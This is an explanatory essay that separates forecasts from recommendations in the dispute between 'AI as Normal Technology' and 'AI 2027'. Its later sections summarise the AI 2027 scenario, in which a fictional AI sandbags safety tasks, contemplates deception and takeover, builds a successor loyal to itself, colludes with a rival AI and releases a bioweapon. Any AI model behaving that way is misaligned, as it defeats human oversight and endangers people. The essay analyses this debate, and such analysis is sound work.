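# Forecasts and recommendations in the dispute between AI as Normal Technology and AI 2027

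## The two accounts and the kinds of claim they make

*AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* are two accounts of the future of artificial intelligence (AI), published two weeks apart in April 2025. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world as deeply as electricity did, and about as slowly. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, is a fictional timeline in which AI overtakes all humans by the end of 2027 and, in one of two endings, later kills nearly all of them.

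Many commentators have since looked for a middle position between the two documents. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, doubt that this can work, because they think the two views rest on different ideas of how technology affects society. The documents also contain both forecasts and recommendations, and a reader who doesn't separate them can easily mistake a disagreement about one for a disagreement about the other.

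### The two documents

Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" on 15 April 2025, for a symposium at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet, which people and firms took decades to absorb, not that its effects will be minor. They think people can and should keep control of AI as they do of other tools. They see many steps between a new AI method and a changed economy. Someone has to build a product, people have to learn to use it, and firms and laws have to change around it, and each step can happen only so fast. Their main example is the electric motor, which did little for factory productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until owners rebuilt their factories around the production line. They therefore worry less about how fast laboratories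 improve AI than about how people use it. In September 2025 they listed three *New York Times* opinion pieces from a single month that discussed the essay in depth, as well as articles in *The Economist* and *The New Yorker*, and called it the most influential thing either of them had done.

*AI 2027* comes from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Lifland went through the plot with the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to speed up its own AI research. By early 2027 its models can do nearly all of its programming, and Chinese spies steal one of them. By the end of the year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. Staff have meanwhile noticed signs that the models are sabotaging safety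 research, someone leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of officials and company people votes on whether to slow down. If it votes to race on, the result is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes, and in 2030 they release a bioweapon. If it votes to slow down, the company spends a few months moving to a safer design, which works.

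*AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, reports that the *AI 2027* website had almost a million visitors within weeks. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produce a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put the readership in the millions but don't explain the figure. Both they and Axios' *First look* (2026) name US Vice President JD Vance as a reader. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Filan that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible.

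Narayanan and Kapoor later joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen in listing what they agree on, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published a second long story, *AI 2040*, about a slower and safer course.

### Five kinds of claim

Narayanan and Kapoor present their essay as a description, a prediction and a prescription, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors deny mixing prediction with recommendation. Checking either statement requires distinguishing five kinds of claim.

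A description is a claim about how things are now. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Anyone with the data can check a description, but the two camps still disagree about the current speed of diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that each side grows surer of its own reading as more evidence comes in.

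A forecast, which many of the writers also call a prediction, is a claim about what will happen. In Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that for at least fifty years there will be many jobs that humans do better than the best AI. Forecasters who are unsure spread their belief over many possible dates. If they give a single date, it may be the mode, which is the most likely year, or the median, which is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median falls later than the mode when progress could be a little faster than expected but also much slower. In the notes to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe 2027 as something like the authors' mode, and Kokotajlo's own median at the time was 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor present what they consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. Comparing the two documents therefore means comparing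 one group's most likely year with the other group's median outcome.

A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if someone takes, or fails to take, a stated action. The AI Futures Project made one in its 2026 story, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 if the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay it, and in 2030 if they do not. Many other "if" sentences in the dispute link one event to another without including an action, so they can't be used to compare options. For instance, both camps accept in the joint statement that the world would stop being normal if strong AGI came into use within ten years. Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, faster and more cheaply.

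Plain and conditional forecasts are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because any forecast about society depends on a guess about what people will do. For example, *AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess about the future, which makes it a plain forecast. Semafor, looking back a year later, read it as a prediction of what will happen if AI progress continues unchecked, which makes it a conditional one. If governments step in and nothing terrible follows, the plain forecast has failed, but the conditional one has not been tested.

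A recommendation is a claim about what someone should do. Both camps agree on several in their joint statement in Asterisk, including that developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures. A verb such as "should" usually identifies a recommendation, but one is harder to spot in a story, where a sensible character does what the author would like real people to do.

A scenario is a dated story of one possible course of events, which its authors may or may not think is the most likely. Kokotajlo's team offered *AI 2027* as a best guess, but calls its 2026 story a recommendation and not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team gives the plan in the 2026 story, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Both stories are dated by month and include statistics and invented officials, so readers can't tell from a scenario's form what kind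 of claim it makes and have to look for what its authors say about it.

A detailed scenario is an odd sort of forecast, even when offered as a best guess, because each added detail makes the whole less likely. Lifland told Filan that he and his colleagues wanted AI 2027 to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, and that they tried to choose the likeliest course on the large questions of timing, the AI's loyalty and the government's role. They also gave the AI particular goals, though he recalled putting only a 10% or 20% chance on those being right. Always choosing the likeliest next step would not have solved the problem. If every month carries a 3% chance of something wild, to use Lifland's example, a writer who picks the likeliest event each month will never include anything wild. Yet over two years, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event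 is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Kokotajlo, in an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality", a looser test than forecasters normally use.

### Why no recommendation follows from a forecast alone

The philosopher David Hume remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. The same gap separates forecasts, which are claims about what will be, from recommendations.

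Two people can be right to believe the same forecast and still have reason to do opposite things. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a hurricane hitting a harbour town on Thursday at 30%. A skipper there can pay $2,000 for a crane to lift her boat ashore; if she leaves it in the water and the storm hits, she loses $40,000. Lifting the boat saves her 0.3 × $40,000 = $12,000 on average, so she should pay for the crane. Her neighbour could spend $3,000 on shutters for his summer house that would prevent $5,000 of storm damage. They would save him 0.3 × $5,000 = $1,500 on average, so he should not buy them. In general, it is worth spending C to avoid a loss of L when the probability of the storm is greater than C/L, which is 5% for the skipper and 60% for the neighbour.

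These calculations depended on two things besides the warning. The first was a conditional forecast of what each action would achieve. The skipper assumed that her boat would be safe ashore. If the sea is going to flood the boatyard too, lifting the boat won't save it, and she should not hire the crane even if the storm is certain. Weather forecasters may know nothing about boatyards. The second was a view of which outcomes are better, which was easy to miss because the example put everything in dollars. It is easier to see when a mayor must decide whether to order an evacuation. Some frail patients may die on the road who would have survived the storm if they had stayed, and she has to weigh those deaths against the drownings she hopes to prevent. Better satellites would improve her estimate of how many people die in each case, but they would not help her decide how to weigh one group against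 the other.

Writers on AI often go from a forecast to a recommendation without arguing that the policy would work or that its aims matter most. After Lifland and Kapoor debated in May 2025, dkalish did this in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. He argued that if the predictions in *AI 2027* deserve to be taken seriously, policymakers should fund research on aligning AI with human values and on interpreting what happens inside the models, and that if AI resembles earlier technologies, they should work through existing regulators. Both programmes are reasonable, but the one for fast progress also assumes that such research can succeed in the time left and that it deserves the money more than other uses do. Another reader could accept every date in the scenario but believe that a pause would hand the lead to China, and that this would be worse than the risk of carrying on, and so conclude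 that America should go faster. The committee in *AI 2027* faces this choice, and its members still have to vote even though they all see the same warning signs and know that a Chinese rival is a few months behind.

People who expect opposite things from AI can support the same measure if it does some good whether AI moves fast or slowly. In their joint statement, the two sides call their long-run forecasts "wildly" different, yet they agree on outside audits of AI systems, protection for whistleblowers, and building technical expertise inside government.

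Everyone involved thinks human extinction would be terrible, which narrows the room for disagreement about values but does not eliminate it. People who agree on this can still differ over how much growth, medical progress or freedom to give up to make extinction slightly less likely, and over who should have the power to enforce that trade-off.

### Where the disagreement might lie

Narayanan and Kapoor might disagree with Kokotajlo's team about what will happen: when strong AGI will arrive, if it does, and whether greater AI capability leads to power over people. They might also disagree about what to do, even if they agreed on every date. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning policy that builds the capacity to withstand and adapt to harms instead of restricting who has the technology. Someone might prefer that for reasons that have little to do with timing.

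The two sides might also differ over what a forecast does once people have read it. People in a harbour town can't change a hurricane's path by believing the warning, but they can change the death toll. If forecasters say they expect 200 deaths and the town empties, their number will be wrong because people trusted it. The future of AI is more like the death toll, since the companies and governments whose choices will shape it are also reading the forecasts. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote in *AI 2027* that they wanted to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures. When they ask Narayanan and Kapoor for a comparable picture of 2035 or 2045, the two decline. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such scenarios meaningful only within the other side's worldview, and they stress that human choices could still bring about radically different futures, including the one in *AI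 2027*.

The two camps may disagree about what will happen, what to do, or what the act of forecasting does, and different evidence bears on each. Some of the predicted dates can be checked once they pass, but that won't settle how much safety is worth. Finding out what a published forecast did requires looking at the people who acted on it.

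## What AI as Normal Technology forecasts and what it recommends

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "AI is normal technology" to describe AI today, predict how it will develop, and prescribe how people should treat it. They mostly take these in turn. In the first two parts they forecast how quickly AI will change the economy and what work people will do once AI is far more advanced. In the third they assess the risks, and in the fourth they advise governments. In slides of the same title on the World Bank's website, Narayanan outlined the paper as four questions, and only the last, "What should policymakers do?", calls for a recommendation.

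In some of its most important sentences, AI as Normal Technology claims both that something will happen and that it should. A few of its forecasts will come true only if people act as it recommends.

### The claims sorted by kind

Narayanan and Kapoor's central forecast is that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They think a sudden leap in AI methods is possible, but say their argument would hold even if AI research became arbitrarily fast, because products and organisations would still change slowly.

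*AI as Normal Technology* also forecasts that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, which includes telling it precisely what to do, monitoring it and stepping in when it fails. Factory work changed similarly when people moved from manual labour to running machines. The paper predicts that market forces will drive most of this shift, since badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth a firm's money.

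Two narrower forecasts are easier to test. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. Chance limits how well anyone can do at this, and they believe good human forecasters are already close to that limit. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. This is a harder test than one evaluation they discuss, in which researchers measured a model's persuasiveness partly by whether people would give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without much persuading. They concede that both forecasts need to be more precise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for small human failings such as impatience.

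Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first among their recommendations. They sort resilience policies into four groups and expect three to help whatever AI turns out to be: protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press; building knowledge and technical skill, including inside government; and direct measures such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. The fourth group, which includes releasing open models and promoting competition, would help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. They also want governments to treat better evidence as a goal in its own right, reject nonproliferation, and help AI spread, for example by training workers, opening up public data and clarifying the law. They note that the number of registered drones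 rose rapidly after American regulators set clear rules for small drones in 2016.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's large economic effects will take decades | Forecast | A jump in output across many industries within a few years of a new capability |
| More and more human work will consist of controlling AI | Forecast | Firms that hand whole processes to AI, profit from it and keep few people to supervise |
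| AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting | Forecast | A lasting AI lead over teams of trained people with simple tools |
| AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at persuading others against their own interest | Forecast | Tests in which AI does much better than trained persuaders when the listener has something real to lose |
| Governments should make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk | Recommendation | Evidence that some shocks are too large to withstand, or a greater willingness to give up freedom for safety |
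| Governments should make reducing uncertainty a goal | Recommendation | Evidence that waiting to learn more costs too much |
| Governments should reject nonproliferation | Recommendation | A way to enforce it at a bearable cost |
| Governments should help AI spread | Recommendation | A judgement that faster use would do more harm than good |
| Societies probably will not, and should not, allow rapid scaling of experiments for AI development | Both | For the forecast, societies that allow it; for the recommendation, benefits that justify the harm |
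| Many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to it | Both | For the description, AI that gets round such limits by improving itself; for the recommendation, a safer place to put them |
| People can, and should, remain in control of AI | Both | For the forecast, a lasting loss of control; for the recommendation, a reason to prefer one |

### Sentences that contain a "will" and a "should"

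In Part I, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that once AI has learned what people already know, it will have to interact with people and organisations to learn anything new in areas such as medicine or economic policy. These experiments have social costs, which limit how fast anyone can run them. The two write that societies "probably will not (and should not)" allow AI developers to scale up such experiments rapidly.

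The words outside the brackets are a forecast about what governments, ethics boards and the public will do, and the words inside are a moral judgement. A reader can accept one without the other. A drug company executive might agree that regulators will go on requiring long trials, but think the delay is a scandal that costs lives. A pessimist might agree that nobody should experiment freely on the public, but expect companies to do it anyway.

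The view that societies should prohibit harmful experiments by AI developers may slightly support the forecast that they will, because lawmakers often ban what nearly everyone thinks wrong. But people also fail to stop many things they disapprove of, and Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in Part III. Social media companies, they write, have arguably neglected safety in the algorithms that choose what users see. Competition from TikTok pushed rival companies to rely more heavily on those algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. They explain the contrast with cars and aircraft partly by the difficulty of tracing social media's harms to a particular product. If AI developers' experiments caused similarly diffuse harm, societies might end up allowing them without ever deciding to.

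In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the constraints on AI "are (and should be)" outside the AI itself. Suppose a bank requires two employees to approve any large transfer. An AI that drafts transfers cannot escape that rule by rewriting its own code. If the only safeguard were the AI's training to refuse suspicious transfers, a later version might lose it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI cannot overcome external limits simply by improving its own design, which is why the prospect of self-improving AI worries them less than it worries Kokotajlo's team.

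That conclusion is a forecast, and it holds only while people keep the limits in place. The bank might drop its rule to save money, or the two employees might start approving transfers without reading them. An AI might also talk them into it. The narrow forecast about persuasion is therefore very important to the rest of the essay. If AI became far better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests, every safeguard that relies on a person saying no would weaken, even if the rules stayed the same. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this link, writing that controlling AI is much more tractable if it is no more capable than people with AI assistance, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern".

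### How the forecasts depend on the advice

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow diffusion includes the kind of rules they want to keep. They listed about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as which defendants will reoffend, and found that most still rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They say safety is a major reason. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Its developers had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulators often enforce caution in such areas, citing the American Food and Drug Administration and the European Union's AI Act, so they predict that diffusion will stay slow wherever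 mistakes could do serious harm. They add that when new high-stakes uses appear, "we can and must regulate them".

AI as Normal Technology forecasts that people will keep regulating AI and recommends that they do. If governments repealed the rules and hospitals widely adopted untested AI, the forecast would be wrong, but the recommendation might look even better.

Part of the forecast would still hold after repeal. Firms would still have to reorganise, as the owners of electrified factories did, and much of what a firm knows is not written down, so developers may have to adapt an AI product to each firm. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they have seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks even where regulation is absent. Deregulation would probably weaken their forecast most in areas like medicine and transport, where rules do much to slow adoption, and least in ordinary offices.

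On competition between countries, AI as Normal Technology reports no sign that governments are rushing to adopt AI haphazardly. It urges the safety community to keep up the pressure on policymakers so that this doesn't change.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that it is currently "accurate or useful" to picture AI as a humanlike mind when studying its effects on society. These are separate claims, because an inaccurate picture can still be useful. Navigators, for example, found their way across oceans by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth. Usefulness also depends on the purpose, and Narayanan and Kapoor say in a note that whether an individual user should think of a chatbot as an intern or a tutor is a separate question.

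The best argument in "AI as Normal Technology" for the usefulness of describing AI as a tool is practical. Engineers who think of a model as a humanlike judge of which requests are dangerous will want to give it a lot of personal information about its users so that it can judge well. This makes the system less secure, because it creates a new store of data to steal. Engineers who think of the model as a tool will put the defences elsewhere, for instance in the filters that catch fraudulent emails. This is a good reason to talk about AI as a tool when designing defences against fraud, but it doesn't show that future AI systems will behave like tools. An official whose main fear is an AI that deceives its makers may have good reason to talk about it as an agent.

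Values may also connect the forecasts to the recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a bundle of mutually reinforcing assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods, predictions "and (possibly) values". The "possibly" seems too cautious for Part IV, where they argue that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their examples of a policy that restricts freedom is requiring licences to develop certain AI models. They are also more concerned about people using AI to exploit or dominate others than about AI escaping control. Someone who cares less about liberty, or more about avoiding even a tiny chance of extinction, could accept all their forecasts and still want licences.

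It is harder to say whether values also influence the forecasts. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical response on Substack, suggests that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong.

### What the authors said in September 2025

The guide gives Narayanan and Kapoor's fullest account of how their forecast and advice fit together. When Kokotajlo's team asks them about 2027, they answer that the world will look much as it did in 2025. They won't write scenarios for later decades, partly because human choices could lead to very different futures, and they conclude that AI as normal technology is "as much a prescription as a prediction".

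This argument has a gap. If the future depends on what people choose, then a forecast of slow change is also a forecast of their choices. That makes the forecast uncertain and probably conditional, but it doesn't make it advice. To recommend the slow, controlled future, Narayanan and Kapoor also need to claim that it is better than the others, which they argue elsewhere, mainly in Part IV.

Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor don't write scenarios is that the social effects of technology are hard to predict even when the technology itself is not. They call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" eerily accurate, but say its predictions about society mostly pointed the wrong way, as Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast. They add that few observers foresaw the harm that flattering chatbots would do to some users' mental health, while the widely predicted wave of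 AI election manipulation did not arrive. They think the social effects of AI over the next three to five years would be anyone's guess even if AI itself stopped improving.

Narayanan and Kapoor can forecast decades of gradual change without contradicting their view that the next five years are hard to predict. Similarly, an actuary can be confident that few people who are now sixty will be alive in fifty years, without knowing how any of them will die. But the actuary has mortality tables, while Narayanan and Kapoor have only a handful of earlier technologies and must assume that AI resembles them.

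They also describe their thesis as "almost tautological". The part closest to a tautology is the claim that AI benefits or harms people when someone deploys it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that people can intervene at many steps in between. They say that readers who find this obvious look for a more specific meaning of "normal" that isn't there. They mean only that "we should treat AI like we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies."

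That last sentence is a disputed recommendation. The claim that the steps will take decades isn't a tautology either, since events could prove it wrong. If the thesis is only the near-tautology that a long chain of causes separates better AI from a changed world, Kokotajlo's team could accept most of it. AI 2027 has such a chain too, but its fictional company gets through it quickly by using its AI to do research and then to advise the government. Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this by observing that opposed worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. This explains why the two camps talk past each other, but it also means that a thesis can seem obvious to its supporters and still be false.

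### One word for three claims

The word "normal" has a different meaning in each of the three claims, and a reader may object to this. In the description, it means that AI today resembles earlier technologies. In the forecast, it means that AI will continue to resemble them, and in the prescription, that people should govern AI as they governed them. A defender can answer evidence of unusually fast adoption by falling back on the recommendation, and a call for unusual rules by pointing to the forecast, without either claim being tested. The authors' statements do differ in emphasis. In UMass Amherst's *AI as Normal Technology with Arvind Narayanan*, the announcement of a talk, the framework "predicts" that AI's effects will unfold slowly, whereas in the guide it is mainly about how people should treat AI.

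The word "normal" also has associations that Narayanan and Kapoor did not intend. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, treated the choice of the word as a matter of rhetoric. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it has misled some readers. They write in the guide that they would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology", but they doubted that this would convey their opposition to treating AI as an exception. The plainer title would have removed the suggestion that AI is harmless, but readers would still have had to work out which of the three claims they were agreeing with.

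Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to *AI as Normal Technology* for the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputes six theses. The first four, which are mostly forecasts, are that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to AI progress, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that people can contain the risks by controlling AI without first making it share their aims. The last two are recommendations that governments can set aside "speculative" risks and distant ones. Alexander calls Narayanan and Kapoor perhaps 75% allies, since they too want transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reports.

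He answers only half of the passage about experiments. He quotes the sentence containing "(and should not)" and argues that AI may come to need far fewer experiments, but he doesn't discuss whether societies should ban the ones Narayanan and Kapoor want banned. A teenager learns to drive within months, so he sees no reason why AI should always need decades. He adds that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and that a better learner might extract social knowledge from them. If he is right, the forecast that experiments will slow AI down is doubtful, even if societies ban every experiment that Narayanan and Kapoor want them to ban.

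Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the question. They classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, as speculative, but not nuclear war. Alexander admits that they "make no explicit recommendations" about speculative risks, but he interprets them as telling policymakers not to focus on them. He objects that forecasters disagree wildly about nuclear war too, and that in early March 2020 many people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as too speculative to worry about.

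Narayanan and Kapoor recommend more research on risks, early warning systems and a readiness to change course, so they are not asking governments to ignore catastrophic misalignment. Alexander has some grounds for reading them that way, because they write that if AI is normal technology, risks such as inequality and mass surveillance become far more important than catastrophic ones. But that ranking is conditional. His pandemic example is an argument against governments doing nothing until they are certain, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose.

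His most telling point is about the people who are supposed to be careful. Two days before he began writing, a major social media site released an untested update to its chatbot, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The company withdrew it briefly and put it back, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. He treats part of the forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" as a hope that cautious executives will run AI companies and wise institutions will deliberate before adopting AI. He shares that hope, but wants to prepare for a world in which most of a profession takes up AI within a year and its institutions hardly notice.

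Narayanan and Kapoor responded in the guide that Alexander mostly talks past them. They disagree with him about what the main points of disagreement are, so they declined to answer him point by point and offered moderated conversations instead. They give the forecasting contest as an example. Alexander had argued that there is no reason evolution would have given humans the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had never claimed that it did, because they think human abilities come from tools and training, not biology.

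The complaint is fair about biology, but this defence makes the forecast in AI as Normal Technology harder to test. If better AI also makes human forecasters better, and AI is always compared with people who use it, it is hard to say what result would show AI pulling ahead. The forecast remains testable only if the human teams are limited to simple automated tools, as the essay specifies.

The two sides also disagree about how careful institutions are with AI, and not only because they talk past each other. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. They also argue that malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation stop doctors from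 using AI irresponsibly. These external limits, which are part of their thesis, are strong in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say in the guide what would similarly constrain a social media company that updates its own chatbot.

### Whether each half stands without the other

Someone can consistently accept the paper's economic forecast but doubt its safety argument and reject its advice. The forecast is largely about how long firms take to change, and Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that it shares little with their argument about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson took this position in 2026. He agreed that AI's effects on jobs would be slow, but wanted governments to be able to stop companies from releasing dangerous models.

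Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in May 2026 in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, and conceded that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a new tool. The essay's best-known forecast, that AI will diffuse slowly, therefore gives little reassurance about misuse and little support for its best-known recommendation, resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan defend resilience against misuse with a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability.

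Much of the advice also stands without the forecast. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years has at least as much reason to want early warning systems and expert regulators, and Narayanan and Kapoor designed three of their four groups of policies with that in mind. Such a person might want limits outside the AI even more, since a safeguard inside a misaligned system would give very little protection. The support for open models depends more on the forecast. If the forecast is wrong and superintelligence is possible, then by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, releasing models openly could let loose a system that nobody can control. They concede in a note to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself recursively.

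The forecast that people will stay in control depends more heavily on policymakers following the advice. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and that AI-assisted attacks are a real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids. They say resilience requires only that governments get better at ordinary policymaking, but they describe the American federal government as sclerotic and its resilience efforts so far as underwhelming. They expect that policymakers who do not invest in resilience will be forced into restrictions that cost more and work less well.

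This forecast is conditional, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that the condition for the good outcome is not being met. A reader who trusts their description of the government should therefore be less confident than they were in April 2025 that AI will remain under control without drastic measures. This barely affects the economic forecast, since a government that is slow to act does little to help firms reorganise. In the guide, they said they were expanding the framework into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027, and had begun to identify the specific reforms that adopting AI might require.

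## What AI 2027 forecasts and what its authors recommend

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who put their forecasts and advice in one essay, Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried to keep theirs separate. In April 2025 they published AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, and promised that recommendations would follow. They published a full set of recommendations in July 2026, also as a story. By then, some readers had taken AI 2027 for an argument that AI companies should slow down.

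### What the authors say the scenario is

*AI 2027* describes its scenario in the introduction as a best guess, "not a recommendation or exhortation," and says its goal was predictive accuracy. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true. They say they are "emphatically" not doing this and hope the events in the story never happen.

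Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are not predicting this outcome to help bring it about, as a shareholder might predict that a price will rise so that other people buy. That can be true even if they hope their forecast will lead people to prevent the outcome, as someone might tell friends that the ice on a lake is thin so that they stay off it.

AI 2027 treats its forecasts through the end of 2026 as more reliable than its later ones, because they mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the fictional AI speeds up AI research, and the authors consider the results much harder to predict. By October 2027, when the committee meets, they are guessing at the strategy of AI systems that outperform the best people in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

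### The vote and the two endings

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has built Agent-4, an AI that is better than any human at AI research. An older model, Agent-3, checks it and finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks with random noise added to its workings, as though it had been using some of its ability to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. This evidence is not conclusive. After the leak to the press, the White House sets up the committee that has to vote.

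The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. They argue that the whole project depends on Agent-4 and that a takeover is a serious possibility if OpenBrain keeps trusting it. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. To slow down without losing its lead, America would have to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

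If the committee votes to carry on, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. The American and Chinese AIs later agree on a shared successor, which inherits the aims of both. Once robots have taken over enough of the economy that it no longer needs people, the shared AI releases a bioweapon.

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, according to AI Futures Project's summary in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). People stay in control, though perhaps not many of them. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expected that if companies managed to align AI, power would by default pass to a few dozen technology oligarchs and members of the American executive branch, and that one could fairly call the result "technofeudalism". Rodriguez and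 Cox describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They then wrote a more hopeful ending from the same starting point by asking what would most likely lead to people staying in control. This ending was harder to write because the situation at the vote was already bad. In a box headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", they say that they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch and that their eventual advice will be quite different.

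The race ending is therefore a guess about what would happen after the vote, while the slowdown ending is a guess about how things would have gone if they had gone well. A real committee would also need to know how likely things are to go well if it votes to slow down.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 committees face this decision. Sixty race on, and two of those keep control of their AI. Forty slow down, and eight of those keep control. Eight of the ten successful committees slowed down, so the most likely happy ending includes a slowdown. Slowing down still succeeds only 20% of the time, though that is better than about 3% for racing. A reader who sees one slowdown followed by one happy ending could easily believe that slowing down usually works.

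*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Larsen once did safety research, suggests that the real odds are poor. The commentator finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending and calls it an exercise in hope. He doesn't object to such exercises as long as their authors flag them, as AI 2027's authors did.

Within the scenario, however, AI 2027's authors think the committee should slow down rather than race. This doesn't mean they recommend that the world get itself into the committee's position or copy what OpenBrain does afterwards.

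### Whether they wrote it to encourage a slowdown

Some critics call the scenario advocacy because readers choose an ending when they reach the vote, and one choice leads to extinction and the other to survival. The authors' remarks give the critics some support. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo compared the world to a bus heading for a cliff and said the best hope was to get the driver to brake. He hoped that the more people thought about the dangers, the more they would steer away from them. Alexander, who did both writing and publicity for the project, hoped the scenario would make powerful AI within three to five years feel plausible, or at least get people to explain precisely why they disagreed.

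Kokotajlo also told Sun that he and his colleagues had not written the story "with any particular lesson in mind". Most fiction, he said, is dangerous to learn from because it aims to entertain or prove a point, whereas they were trying to guess what would happen. Their method fits this account. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the whole thing and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

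Some of these exercises surprised the team, which suggests its members weren't writing toward a moral they had already chosen. In one, players used their superhuman AI to build a reliable lie detector. The American and Chinese leaders could then test each other's cabinets daily for plans to break a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to trust. The president also used the device to test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors before that.

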